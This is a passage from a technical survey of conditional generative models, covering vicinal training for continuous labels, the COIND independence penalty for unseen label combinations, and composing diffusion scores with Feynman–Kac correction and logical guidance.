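| Steps merged | 4 | 0.358 | 5.6° | 610 |
| Steps merged | 2 | 0.576 | 12.0° | 840 |

Using four evaluations reduces image quality somewhat compared with ordinary guidance, but doesn't reduce label accuracy. Two evaluations are too few. Even so, CcGAN-AVAR generates images about 26 times as fast as CAViLD at 256 × 256 pixels.

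These tables give little evidence of how much the shared examples contribute, because each new model changed several things at once. On the small road images, for instance, compression cut iCCDM's SFID from 0.501 to 0.270, while label error rose from 4.9° to 5.8°. One experiment isolates the effect of the windows, but only in the compression network. Adding them reduced the label error of the finished images from 6.9° to 5.7°, with most of the improvement at extreme steering angles, where images are rarest. SFID hardly changed (0.260 against 0.255). Much the same group of researchers developed every model in the tables and ran the comparison, so evidence from other groups is valuable.

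### A trial on steel microstructures

*Data-efficient continuous conditional denoising diffusion model for microstructure generation* (Ramgopal, Nimmal Haribabu and colleagues, 2026) applies the CCDM recipe to images of the microscopic grains in low-carbon steel after cooling. The only condition is the average manganese concentration, which ranges from 0.0021 to 0.0220 as a fraction of atoms. More manganese stabilises austenite, one of the steel's two phases, and at high concentrations the austenite forms horizontal bands. A physical simulation can produce such images, but it is too slow for adjusting production in real time.

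The dataset contains 40,000 simulated images of 256 × 256 pixels, of which 32,000 were used for training. The researchers simulated 1,000 manganese values, but storing them at low precision merged some, leaving 746 distinct values. They used a hard window with a radius of 0.00024, about 1.2% of the range. On average, such a window holds about 18 of the 746 values and nearly 800 training images, so the dataset is not sparse compared with UTKFace or Steering Angle, but it is small for training a diffusion model from scratch on fine structures.

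Ramgopal and colleagues tested the model on ten manganese concentrations absent from training, with 100 generated and 100 simulated images for each. The model reproduced the grain sizes, the share of each phase and the onset of banding well, with larger deviations at high manganese. They then set the radius to zero, which restores ordinary training. Individual images still looked right, but they matched the requested concentration less accurately. The bands were wrong at some concentrations, and the distribution of grain counts hardly changed with the concentration requested. They present the comparison in plots without an overall score, so it shows that sharing examples helped but not by exactly how much.

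They also tested smaller datasets. When they removed manganese values together with all their images, banding was already poor at one concentration with 500 values left, and with 100 or 50 values the model captured neither the bands nor the grain boundaries well. When they instead limited the number of images per value, the bands survived down to about 1,000 images, but the grain boundaries broke up. The number of distinct conditions thus mattered most for how the structure depends on manganese, and the number of images for fine detail. With 50 values, a window of the original radius would hold only about one of them, leaving almost nothing to share. They did not train models without the vicinal loss on these smaller datasets, although that comparison would have been the most direct test of its claimed data efficiency.

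Some generated grain boundaries remained open even with the full dataset, which distorts grain counts because two grains count as one when the boundary between them has a gap. Sampling takes 9 to 10 seconds per image with 250 steps, a quarter of the time for the full 1,000 steps.

### Several continuous labels at once

Except in some engineering work, these methods condition on a single number. Each added label makes the window less useful, because an example has to be close to the target on every label. Suppose 10,000 examples are spread evenly over labels that each run from 0 to 1. A window that extends 0.05 to each side of the target covers a tenth of each range. It holds about 1,000 examples with one label, 100 with two, 10 with three and one with four.

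The developer can widen the window, at the cost of more bias. With $k$ labels and $n$ examples the window holds $N = n(2\kappa)^k$, so the bound becomes

$$L^2\kappa^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n(2\kappa)^k}$$

The bound's minimum falls only as $n^{-2/(k+2)}$, so it falls more slowly for larger conditions, as the general error rates do. The table shows the resulting errors, taken as the square root of the bound.

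| Labels | Examples within 0.05 on each side | Half-width needed for 100 examples | Data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 8× |
| 2 | 100 | 0.05 | 16× |
| 3 | 10 | 0.11 | 32× |
| 4 | 1 | 0.16 | 64× |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 256× |

With six labels, a window that holds 100 examples covers almost half of each label's range. A neighbour may then be a face 25 years older than the one requested, and it can differ proportionally as much in the other five labels. For about 98% of possible targets, the window also extends past the end of at least one range and loses some of its examples.

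When labels vary together, as children's ages and heights do, typical requests have more neighbours than this calculation suggests. A request for a tall toddler has few close neighbours, so an adaptive window would have to widen a lot to reach its minimum number of examples, and might then contain a mixture of ordinary toddlers and tall older children.

*CcDPM* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used soft windows with several continuous labels for inverse design, in which an engineer specifies the performance and the model proposes a design that achieves it. Its diffusion model outperformed the best GANs on one synthetic and three real design problems. However, designs described by a modest set of numbers are easier to learn than images, and the result does not show how many labels the windows can handle. In the CAViLD paper's tests on images with one label, CcDPM followed the label poorly,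 with an error of 24° on RC-49.

Another approach uses no window. *Continuous Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks (cGAN) with Generator Regularization* adds a penalty to the generator's loss that grows when a small change in the condition causes a large change in the output. The method was designed for conditions that are both continuous and high-dimensional, and it needs no minimum number of examples near a target. However, it also assumes that images change smoothly with the condition. Where the true images change quickly, as when bands suddenly appear in steel, the penalty pushes the generator towards a change that is too gradual.

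### Labels without neighbours

There is no measurable distance between "cube" and other classes, so a window cannot be used to choose which of their images to share. For a mixed request, such as a cube of a certain size, a window over size still works only if the training set contains cubes of similar sizes.

GAN training can fail badly when classes share too little. In 2022 Shahbazi, Danelljan and colleagues reported that on small datasets a GAN trained with class labels could collapse, producing only a few distinct images, while training without labels on the same images worked. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) similarly reports that when a few classes have most of the images, the imbalance harms conditional GANs more than unconditional ones. All classes share most of a conditional generator's weights, but each class also has its own normalisation parameters, which learn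 only from that class's images.

Shahbazi and colleagues avoided the collapse by starting training without labels and introducing the class information gradually. Training without labels is like using a window that covers every class, which gives the largest possible bias and the smallest variance. The model then needs each class's few examples only to learn how that class differs from the others, as in the joint model of Wang and colleagues.

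## Training a model to treat labels as independent

A class such as "pink" has no neighbouring classes to borrow images from. A developer can instead assume that each label has its own separate effect on the image, and train the model accordingly. Gaudi and colleagues' method, COIND, does this by adding one term to the diffusion loss. The method was motivated by measurements of how far ordinary diffusion models depart from conditional independence.

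### How correlated labels spoil single-label predictions

The measurements use handwritten digits in ten colours, with uniform, non-uniform and partial support. With non-uniform support, each digit has two favoured colours that make up about half of its images. With partial support, each digit appears only in its two favoured colours, except 9, which appears in only one. That leaves 19 of the 100 combinations, the minimum an additive model needs.

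Gaudi and colleagues requested each combination in two ways. A direct query gives the network both labels at once. A composed query uses the single-label identity, adding the network's prediction for "4" alone to its prediction for "pink" alone and subtracting its prediction with no label. One network can make all these predictions because training blanks each label separately at random. The table shows how often both attributes were right. Scores for partial support cover only unseen combinations.

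| Support | Composed query (%) | Direct query (%) | Dependence between labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 98.15 | 99.98 | 0.16 |
| Non-uniform | 86.10 | 99.98 | 0.30 |
| Partial | 7.40 | 33.14 | 2.75 |

The last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probability that the model gives to a pair of labels, given an image, and the product of its probabilities for each label alone. It would be zero if the model treated the labels as independent. This divergence normally cannot exceed 1 bit, so the 2.75 must be on some other scale and is useful only for comparing models.

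The direct query fails on unseen combinations because the training loss never constrains them. The composed query does worse, and it also loses accuracy with non-uniform support, where the model has seen every combination. For a label $a$ and another label $b$, the distribution that the model learns for $a$ alone is

$$p_{\text{train}}(x\mid a)=\sum_b p(x\mid a,b)\,p_{\text{train}}(b\mid a)$$

The images of each combination, $p(x\mid a,b)$, are correct, but the weights $p_{\text{train}}(b\mid a)$ come from the training set. With partial support, "4" alone means a 4 in one of two colours, and "pink" alone means a pink image of one of only one or two digits. If the training set has no pink 4s, no image is probable under both labels. Collecting more images in the same way would only make the model match these weights more closely.

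The weights are correct under uniform support, so they cannot be the cause of the small drop from 99.98% to 98.15%. Noise may be the cause, since the sum of single-label scores is generally exact only for clean images.

### The added loss term

If the labels are independent given the image, the score of a full combination $c=(c_1,\dots,c_n)$ is the unconditional score plus one correction per label. COIND penalises the squared gap between the two sides of that equation:

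$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CI}}=\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\,s(x\mid c)-s(x)-\sum_{i}\big[s(x\mid c_i)-s(x)\big]\Big\|^2$$

Gaudi and colleagues derive this term from the Wasserstein distance between the true distribution of a combination and the distribution targeted by a composed query. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the distance from the true distribution to the model's direct one, plus the distance from the direct one to the composed one. Under some conditions, each of these two distances is at most a constant times the square root of a mean squared gap between scores. The mean squared gap is the ordinary diffusion loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}}$, for the first distance and the new term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CI}}$, for the second. Training uses the simpler sum $\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{CI}}$ because the square roots produce large, unstable gradients.

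For $n$ labels, the full term needs $n+2$ predictions for each image. A cheaper version picks two labels $j$ and $k$ at random and penalises

$$\big\|\,s(x\mid c_j,c_k)-s(x\mid c_j)-s(x\mid c_k)+s(x)\,\big\|^2$$

which takes four predictions however many labels there are. Independence of every pair does not guarantee independence of the whole set. For example, if a third label records whether two coin flips agree, any two of the three labels are independent, but together they are not. Gaudi and colleagues rely on a theorem that the two kinds of independence become equivalent when there are many labels. For the six labels of 3D Shapes, they got slightly better results by testing one label against all the others together.

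One training step works as follows.

1. Draw an image with its labels, and blank each label with probability 0.2.
2. Add noise to the image, predict the noise, and compute the ordinary squared error.
3. Pick two labels at random, and predict the noise in the same image four more times: with the first label only, the second only, both, and neither.
4. Add the two single-label predictions, subtract the other two, and square the result.
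5. Multiply this penalty by $\lambda$, add it to the ordinary error, and update the network.

Each training step therefore evaluates the network five times instead of once. Sampling with a composed query also takes more evaluations than sampling with a direct one. With six labels, it takes seven per sampling step. The method needs a fixed list of labelled attributes, and the developer has to retrain the model whenever an attribute gains a new value.

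### How the penalty reaches unseen combinations

The penalty only ever sees combinations from the training set. In the toy example with no blue spheres, suppose that it reaches zero for red cubes, blue cubes and red spheres. That gives three equations, such as $s(\text{blue},\text{cube})=s(\text{blue})+s(\text{cube})-s$, where $s$ alone is the unconditional score. Adding the equations for blue cubes and red spheres and subtracting the one for red cubes gives

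$$s(\text{blue})+s(\text{sphere})-s=s(\text{blue},\text{cube})+s(\text{red},\text{sphere})-s(\text{red},\text{cube})$$

The left side is the composed query for a blue sphere, and the right side is the reference-cell identity. The composed query now puts blue spheres at (2, 3), as the additive model does, instead of near (1.3, 1.7). Gaudi and colleagues work through a similar case with four Gaussians.

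None of these equations contains the direct score $s(\text{blue},\text{sphere})$, so any improvement on direct queries for unseen combinations comes through the weights that the network shares across conditions. The two parts of the loss can conflict, because the ordinary error still trains the single-label predictions towards the faulty training averages.

### Results on digits and rendered scenes

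The next table compares results on composed queries for COIND, an ordinary diffusion model, and a set of separate models, each trained on one label. The partial-support rows again cover only unseen combinations.

| Data | Support | Ordinary model (%) | One model per label (%) | COIND (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Uniform | 98.15 | 96.40 | 99.99 |
| Coloured digits | Non-uniform | 86.10 | 82.61 | 99.95 |
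| Coloured digits | Partial | 7.40 | 10.85 | 52.38 |
| 3D Shapes | Uniform | 83.75 | 91.19 | 95.31 |
| 3D Shapes | Partial | 51.56 | 62.07 | 91.10 |

COIND almost completely repairs the damage from uneven data. It does less well on digit combinations missing from the training set, where its score averages 52.38% but varies widely. One colour came out right at least 77% of the time with every digit, while another was right less than 20% of the time with five of the ten digits. The scores for individual unseen combinations average about 61%, so they may come from a different run. Some wrong images had the colour of a nearby combination in the training set.

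COIND's gains are less dramatic on direct queries. On the digits with partial support, it raised the accuracy of direct queries on unseen combinations from 33.14% to 68.82%, with a smaller penalty weight than in the table. On 3D Shapes, it raised their accuracy from 95.88% to 99.57%, so even the ordinary model did better on direct queries than COIND did on composed ones (91.10%). The jump from 51.56% to 91.10% therefore comes mainly from repairing the composed query, and a user who always specifies every label would gain much less.

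Composed queries let a user leave some labels open, strengthen one of them or exclude a value. When both models were trained on non-uniform data and prompted for a 4 in any colour, COIND's images varied more in colour than the ordinary model's. The entropy of the colours was 2.63 bits for COIND and 1.71 for the ordinary model, where an even spread over ten colours would give 3.32.

COIND worked less well on requests that exclude a value, such as "not pink". On 3D Shapes with partial support, it raised accuracy on these requests from 34.63% to 53.90%, but it reached only 55.46% even with uniform support. The formula for excluding a value treats the probability of "not pink" as proportional to $1/p(\text{pink}\mid x)$ when it should be $1-p(\text{pink}\mid x)$. It therefore gives ten times as much weight to an image with a 0.1% chance of being pink as to one with a 1% chance, although neither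 is likely to be pink. *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that exact formulas exist for such requests if the labels are categorical and conditionally independent.

### Smiling men

Gaudi and colleagues trained models on photographs of celebrity faces labelled by gender and smile, leaving out smiling men. They then used the models to generate smiling men and computed FID between the generated images and real photographs of smiling men.

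| Query | Model | Both attributes right (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Ordinary model | 2.51 | 61.21 |
| Direct | COIND | 8.63 | 43.97 |
| Composed | Ordinary model | 10.55 | 95.41 |
| Composed | One model per label | 24.20 | 80.40 |
| Composed | COIND | 8.79 | 43.76 |

COIND beats both baselines on FID and on accuracy for the direct query, but it is less accurate than both on the composed query. The paper's claim that COIND beats them on both measures is therefore only partly right. Its accuracy is below 9% on both queries, while choosing one of the four combinations at random would be right 25% of the time. The better FID probably reflects more realistic male faces, since an unsmiling man resembles a smiling one in most respects.

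Every smiling face in the training data belonged to a woman. When Gaudi and colleagues increased the weight of "smiling" in the composed query, the ordinary model also added long hair and earrings. COIND's faces smiled more without gaining either, and COIND's accuracy rose while its FID stayed nearly constant. The 8.79% therefore partly reflects smiles too faint for the classifier to detect. Gaudi and colleagues suggest that a smile is hard to control because it takes up so little of the image.

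When Stable Diffusion 1.5 was fine-tuned on the same photographs, adding the penalty raised accuracy on composed queries from 14.19% to 49.15%, but on direct queries only from 56.57% to 58.57%. This is weak evidence about unseen combinations, because the model's original training data almost certainly included smiling men.

### Choosing the penalty weight

With partial support on the digits, accuracy on composed queries rises and then falls as $\lambda$ increases, even though the measured dependence between labels keeps shrinking. If a network ignores its labels, its four predictions are identical and the terms of the penalty cancel exactly. The model moves towards this solution at large $\lambda$, so a low penalty does not show that a model has learned to combine labels.

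A developer cannot tune $\lambda$ on unseen combinations without images of them. Gaudi and colleagues suggest training an ordinary model first and setting $\lambda$ to the ratio of its two losses. This balances the losses but requires an extra training run. They used values between 0.2 and 1 for the digits and 100 for the faces, so a weight chosen for one dataset may be much too large or too small for another.

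The exact form of the loss also affects accuracy. Gaudi and colleagues trained a second version with the square roots from the bound, and report that their conclusions did not change. This version still beat the ordinary model, but its accuracy on unseen digit combinations was 23.44%, compared with 52.38% without the square roots. On 3D Shapes it was 78.13%, compared with 91.10%. Building the restriction into the network removes the need for a weight. Bradley did this with networks that respond only to nearby marks, but that design suits conditions tied to a place in the image.

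### Labels that interact

Gaudi and colleagues limit their method to attributes that do not influence one another. If colour and shape interacted in the toy example, the penalised model would still put blue spheres at (2, 3), and no data from the seen combinations could reveal the error. The size labels in the Visual Generative Lab may be a real example of such an interaction, because their meaning depends on the shape.

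Yang and Fukumizu (2025) also object, in *Diffusion Models with Double Guidance*, that two labels may be independent given the clean image but dependent given a noised one. Suppose a noised picture is equally likely to have come from a smiling woman or an unsmiling man. "Smiling" and "man" then each have probability one half, so independence would give a smiling man a probability of one quarter, but the true probability is zero. Because COIND applies its penalty to noised images, it can push the learned score away from the true one even when its assumption about clean images is correct.

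They measured the effect on a problem with a known answer. Each output has five numbers, and its labels are five noisy measurements of it, split into two groups. When every measurement mixed all five numbers, COIND's average Wasserstein distance from the correct distribution was 2.75 over 50 repeats. Their own best method, which takes the first group of labels into account when applying the second, averaged 2.39, and a version of it that assumes the two groups are independent given the noised output averaged 4.92. The standard deviations for COIND and their best method were about 3, so the difference between them could be chance.

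The bias therefore exists in principle but was small here, probably because COIND also learns from examples that carry all the labels. The competing methods had only examples with one group of labels each, so COIND had an advantage in the comparison. The comparison also does not test unseen combinations.

Correlated labels are less of an obstacle than these objections might suggest. *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (2026) describes guiding a model towards two properties that each hold for about a quarter of the small photographs it was trained on but occur together in only 1.28%. Adding the two separately learned guidance terms raised the share of samples with both properties from 0.5% to 83.4%. The paper cautions that one pair does not show that any two constraints would combine this well.

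### Training classifiers on generated combinations

A classifier trained on data with a missing combination can learn a false shortcut, such as judging hair colour partly by gender. In *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) tried to prevent this by generating the missing images. They trained diffusion models on celebrity faces labelled by gender and blond hair, but the training set had no blond women. Their method, COIND, raised accuracy on that combination from 41.33% to 85.43%, close to the 96.58% of an ordinary model trained on all combinations.

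The same method with the same $\lambda$ of 100 had failed on smiling men. Hair may be easier to recombine because it covers much more of the image than a smile. The penalty also reduced the measured dependence between labels more in the blond-hair experiment, from 1.68 to 0.36, about the level of the model trained on everything. For smiles, the dependence fell only from 2.44 to 1.82. The blond-hair experiment also used an adjusted weight in the composed query, which made gender features more pronounced.

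Gaudi and colleagues then generated 20,000 faces spread evenly over all four combinations, trained a classifier on them to recognise blond hair, and tested it on real photographs. Their results for classifiers trained on real images come from Mahajan and colleagues. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination the classifier handles worst, and balanced accuracy gives each combination equal weight.

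| Training images | Method | Overall accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Ordinary training | 87.0 | 59.3 | 4.0 |
| Real | Training that targets the worst group | 91.7 | 86.3 | 71.7 |
| Real | Additive classifier of Mahajan and colleagues | 93.0 | 85.7 | 73.3 |
| Generated | Ordinary diffusion model | 90.0 | 79.6 | 55.8 |
| Generated | COIND | 84.1 | 84.0 | 80.7 |

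Training a classifier on images generated by COIND gave the highest worst-group accuracy, 7.4 points above the additive classifier, but the lowest overall accuracy in the table. Gaudi and colleagues attribute the low overall accuracy to a trade-off between matching the training data and enforcing independence. Balanced accuracy was also slightly below that of the two best methods trained on real images. The additive classifier makes a similar assumption about how labels combine, but applies it to real photographs and needs no image generator. Generating images is therefore worth the extra work mainly when errors on the rarest group matter more than the overall error rate.

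## Combining separately learned conditions during sampling

COIND retrains a model so that its scores for single labels combine correctly. Adding the scores of an existing model during sampling takes less compute because it needs no retraining. The result depends on how the sampler handles noise and on how accurate the scores are far from the training images.

### Adding scores at each step

Let $p_a$ be distributions that a model has learned, such as one for each label, and let $w_a$ be a weight for each, which may be negative. The user wants samples from the weighted product:

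$$p_w(x)\;\propto\;\prod_a p_a(x)^{w_a},\qquad s_w(x)=\sum_a w_a\,s_a(x)$$

Both identities for a missing combination have this form, with weights 1, 1 and −1. Classifier-free guidance also has this form, with weight $\omega$ on the conditional distribution and $1-\omega$ on the unconditional one.

At each step, the sampler evaluates the network on the same noised image once for each $p_a$, multiplies each score by its weight, and uses the sum in place of the ordinary score. Soiffer and colleagues trace this practice to composed diffusion, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022, and call it a heuristic because noise introduces error.

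### How noise breaks the sum

The error can be computed for two one-dimensional Gaussians centred on zero, with variances 0.1 and 10 and a weight of ½ each. Multiplying Gaussians adds their weighted inverse variances, so the correct product has an inverse variance of $\tfrac12\cdot10+\tfrac12\cdot0.1=5.05$ and a variance of about 0.2.

Now take a point halfway through sampling, where $\alpha_t^2=\sigma_t^2=\tfrac12$. The noised variances are 0.55 and 5.5, so the summed score is

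$$-\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{1}{0.55}+\tfrac{1}{5.5}\right)x=-1.0\,x$$

The correct score comes from multiplying the distributions first and then adding noise. The noised product has variance $\tfrac12\cdot0.198+\tfrac12=0.60$, so its score is $-1.67\,x$. The summed score pulls samples towards the centre with 60% of the correct strength.

Soiffer and colleagues work out where this leads for the deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise at each step. Let $v_a(t)$ be the variance of component $a$ at noise level $t$, and $V(t)$ the variance of the samples. If the weights add up to 1, then

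$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln V=\sum_a w_a\,\frac{d}{dt}\ln v_a$$

Sampling starts from pure noise, where every variance is 1 and its logarithm is 0. At the end, $\ln V$ is therefore the weighted sum of the $\ln v_a$, which gives $V=0.1^{1/2}\cdot10^{1/2}=1$, five times the correct variance. With variances of 0.01 and 100, the factor would be 50, and it grows without limit as the two variances move further apart. The sampler that adds fresh noise makes similar errors, but this formula does not apply to it.

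The error disappears when each condition controls its own block of coordinates, as in the factorised conditionals of Bradley and colleagues.

### Correcting the sampler with weighted particles

Feynman–Kac correction, which Skreta and colleagues introduced in 2025, corrects the sampling error without retraining. It runs $K$ samples, called particles, side by side and repeatedly replaces the less plausible ones with copies of the more plausible ones. As Soiffer and colleagues explain, the method needs a target at every noise level, and it uses the product of the noised densities because the summed score is exactly the score of that product. This product differs from the noised version of the correct product, but the two are the same once the noise is gone.

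The plain sampler drifts away from these targets, and the weights make up for the drift. The procedure is as follows.

1. Start $K$ particles from pure noise.
2. Move each particle by one ordinary sampling step, using the summed score.
3. Change the logarithm of each particle's weight $W$ by

$$\Delta\ln W=\frac{g(t)^2}{2}\Big(\big\|\textstyle\sum_a w_a s_a\big\|^2-\sum_a w_a\|s_a\|^2\Big)\Delta t$$

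4. Draw $K$ particles from the current set with probabilities proportional to their weights, so that heavy particles multiply and light ones vanish.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the noise is gone, then keep one particle as the finished sample.

In the example above, the bracket at the halfway point is $1.0\,x^2-1.67\,x^2=-0.67\,x^2$, so particles far from zero lose weight. This narrows the distribution, which the plain sampler leaves too wide.

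With one particle there is nothing to choose between, so the method reduces to plain score addition. The fresh noise in each step also matters, because without it two copies of a particle would follow the same path and the set would only lose variety. Computation grows with the number of particles, $K$. Soiffer and colleagues used 500 steps and three scores in their Gaussian tests, so each sample took 1,500 score evaluations with one particle and 384,000 with 256.

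### Separating the two errors

The correction assumes that the scores are right. Let $p_w^\star$ be the true product, $p_w^\theta$ the product of the distributions that the network has learned, and $\tilde p$ the distribution that the sampler draws from. For any distance $D$ between distributions, the triangle inequality gives

$$D(\tilde p,\,p_w^\star)\;\le\;D(\tilde p,\,p_w^\theta)+D(p_w^\theta,\,p_w^\star)$$

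The first term on the right is the sampling approximation error, and the second is the score estimation error. Feynman–Kac correction reduces only the first.

Soiffer and colleagues measured both with two-dimensional Gaussians, which let them replace the learned scores with exact ones. One condition has variances of 10 and 1 in the two coordinates, and the other has 1 and 10. The sampler combines them as $p_1p_2/p_0$, where $p_0$ is a base distribution, comparable to an untreated control. Changing the base's variance changes whether the conditions factorise and whether the product lies where the network has training data.

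The table gives the sliced Wasserstein distance between 5,000 generated points and 5,000 correct ones, computed by projecting both sets onto many random lines and averaging the distances between the projections. Each figure is a mean over 30 runs. The learned scores come from networks trained on 10,000 examples.

| Base variance | Factorised | Target variance | Target inside training data | Learned, 1 particle | Learned, 256 particles | Exact, 1 particle | Exact, 256 particles |
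|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | 1 | Yes | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 20 | No | 0.95 | Yes | 0.096 | 0.079 | 0.066 | 0.033 |
| 1 | Yes | 10 | No | 0.395 | 2.821 | 0.112 | 0.114 |
| 1.1 | No | 5.2 | No | 0.852 | 2.832 | 0.638 | 0.082 |

In the third row, the distance with exact scores is 0.11 for any number of particles. Two sets of 5,000 correct points with this spread would differ by about that much, so the sampler makes no detectable error. With learned scores, the distance rises from 0.39 with one particle to 1.18 with four and 2.82 with 256. The result with 256 particles is nearly as bad as always returning the point at the centre, which would give a distance of about 3.2.

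The network has little training data in the region that matters. In the third row, about 12% of correct samples have both coordinates more than 3 from zero, compared with about 0.1% of the samples from either condition. Increasing the number of examples from 100 to 10,000 reduced the plain sampler's error from 0.97 to 0.39, but with 256 particles the error fell only from 3.51 to 2.82.

Soiffer and colleagues also explain why more particles make things worse. They prove that for factorised conditions the two terms in the weight formula cancel exactly, so no particle should gain or lose weight. With learned scores the terms do not cancel exactly, and the weight changes consist entirely of estimation error. Each resampling step duplicates the particles whose weights these errors raise, and a larger set of particles contains more extreme errors. The error still grew in these tests even though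 they capped the weight changes, which generally limits the damage.

Plain score addition did not fail nearly as badly. The third row's target is about three times as wide as the first row's, which alone should make its distances larger. As a share of the target's standard deviation, the plain sampler's error was about 12% in the third row and 7% in the first. Estimation error was therefore somewhat worse outside the training data, and the correction turned it into a failure. In the fourth row, most of the plain sampler's error comes from sampling, since the error is 0.85 in total and 0.64 even with exact scores. The correction would remove this sampling error only if the scores were exact.

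### Mixtures and furnished rooms

The correction does better on mixtures of Gaussians. In the test inside the training data, the base has six clusters, each condition covers four, and the product concentrates on the two they share. In the test outside the data, each condition has two clusters of its own, and the product lies where all the training distributions have little probability. The table again uses networks trained on 10,000 examples.

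| Particles | Inside: learned | Inside: exact | Outside: learned | Outside: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 3.96 | 4.21 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 2.47 | 2.51 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 2.40 | 1.55 |
| 256 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 2.67 | 1.47 |

Within the data distribution, the correction removes most of the error. Outside it, adding particles helps up to 16 and then makes results worse, though 256 particles still do better than one. A user without exact scores has no obvious way to find the best number.

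Soiffer and colleagues repeated the tests with a separate network for each condition, as a developer combining existing models would. The separate networks usually did worse than one shared network, although they had learned the individual conditions equally well. In the third Gaussian setting, for example, the error with 256 particles was 4.74 with separate networks and 2.82 with a shared one. The mixture outside the data was an exception, where separate networks scored 1.36 with 256 particles. Soiffer and colleagues suggest that sharing weights across conditions limits the estimation error outside the training data.

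Their last experiment uses 256 × 256 images of living rooms, which they generated with a text-to-image model and filtered to 2,000 per class. The rooms are empty or contain a couch, a second object, or both. The second object is either a framed painting, which hangs on the wall and rarely takes up space a couch would need, or a coffee table, which does. They report only sample images for this experiment, not scores.

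In the first setting, the base contains all four classes equally. Each condition gives 98% of its weight to rooms with its own object, and half of those rooms also contain the other object. Plain addition usually produced the couch and painting together but often failed to combine the couch and table. With 16 particles, both pairs appeared correctly. In the second setting, 95% of the base rooms are empty, and 95% of each condition's rooms contain only its object. Couches and paintings appeared together only occasionally, and couches and tables never did. Using 16 particles made the images more warped.

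Soiffer and colleagues count the missing pairs as failures, but the proportions they give imply that pairs should be rare. Rooms with both objects make up about 1.7% of the base and of each condition. The formula therefore gives them a weight of $0.017\times0.017/0.017=0.017$, compared with $0.95\times0.017/0.017=0.95$ for a couch alone or the second object alone. After rescaling, fewer than 1% of correct samples would show both. A sampler that draws only one object per room is therefore nearly correct here, and only the warping is clear evidence of error. The same arithmetic for the first setting gives 96% for both objects, as they intended.

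### How far the impossibility claim reaches

Based on these results, Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that in some well-motivated settings, no method can efficiently sample the product using a standard conditional diffusion model. They define a standard model as one that learns only the scores of the observed conditions, with the usual loss and no design features meant for composition. Their theorems don't prove the conjecture, because they concern exact scores and don't establish how large estimation error must be. Their experiments test only one corrector on one form of product.

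The conjecture is plausible for products that lie far from all the training data, because the loss does not constrain the scores there. It is less plausible for unseen combinations in general, since a standard network with plain addition came within about 12% of the target's spread in the factorised Gaussian test. The claim also does not rule out other designs, such as Bradley's networks that respond only to nearby marks, which drew five objects after training on one. Soiffer and colleagues themselves recommend changing the architecture or adding training after the main run.

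Several other papers from 2026 report better results from combining conditions without retraining the whole model. They differ in how much the model had already learned about the requested combination.

### Requests with "and", "or" and "not"

*Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models* extends score addition to requests such as "red or yellow". Let $s_A$ be the correction that label $A$ adds to the unconditional score, and $\pi_A$ the probability, given the current noised image, that the finished image will have $A$. For labels that exclude each other, the exact rule is

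$$s_{A\text{ or }B}=\frac{\pi_A s_A+\pi_B s_B}{\pi_A+\pi_B}$$

To sample "red or yellow", the sampler weights the correction towards each colour by that colour's probability given the current noised image, so an image that already looks red moves towards red. The usual method gives both corrections a weight of ½ throughout, and can blend red and yellow into orange. For "not $A$", the exact correction is $-\frac{\pi_A}{1-\pi_A}s_A$, where $s_A$ is the correction towards $A$ and $\pi_A$ is the probability of $A$ given the current noised image. This correction shrinks when $A$ is already unlikely. A classifier trained on noised images estimates the probabilities.

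The exact rule for "$A$ and $B$" is to add the two corrections, as composed diffusion already does. The table gives the percentage of images that satisfied the request.

| Request | Digits: fixed weights | Digits: logical guidance | 3D Shapes: fixed weights | 3D Shapes: logical guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ | 80.4 | 80.4 | 82.4 | 82.4 |
| Not $A$ | 99.5 | 96.5 | 98.7 | 96.4 |
| $A$ or $B$ (exclusive labels) | 77.0 | 98.0 | 63.3 | 94.3 |
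| Five "and" or "or" operators | 75.2 | 94.4 | 57.9 | 87.6 |

The gains are large for "or" and for long requests. A request for one full combination, such as a blue sphere, uses only "and", for which the two methods are identical. Both satisfied 63% of "and" requests on celebrity faces. The gains are therefore not evidence about unseen combinations, regardless of which combinations the training data covered.

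The "and" rule is exact only if the labels are independent given the noised image, the assumption that Yang and Fukumizu questioned. A variant of logical guidance replaces each label $A$ with "$A$ and not $B$", where $B$ is the competing label that currently looks most likely. It improved results on "and" requests slightly, from 80.4% to 83.6% on digits and from 82.4% to 86.4% on 3D Shapes.

The same paper applies Feynman–Kac correction to drug design, where the two conditions are proteins that one molecule should bind. Docking software estimates how strongly each generated molecule binds. The correction raised the combined binding score from 73.2 to 80.9, though results varied by several points between repeats. It also lowered the diversity score from 0.89 to 0.73, and the share of molecules that were valid and unique from 98% to 77%. Some loss of variety is expected because resampling copies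 successful particles. There is no correct distribution to compare against, so the binding score cannot reveal the kind of error that Soiffer and colleagues measured.

### Steering towards rare combinations

Other methods steer sampling without using learned conditional scores. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Belkin and Wang, 2026) starts from a model trained without labels and builds a signal for each attribute from labelled example images. The signal has two parts because different information is available at different noise levels.

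At high noise, the sampler moves the sample by the difference between the predictions of two simple Gaussian models, one fitted to images with the attribute and one to all images. At lower noise, it adds a fixed direction to the network's internal activations. To find this direction, Wang and colleagues add a little noise to the labelled images, record the activations, and train a classifier to separate the target from the rest. They then use the directions to which the classifier is most sensitive. For a combination of attributes, the sampler combines the separate signals.

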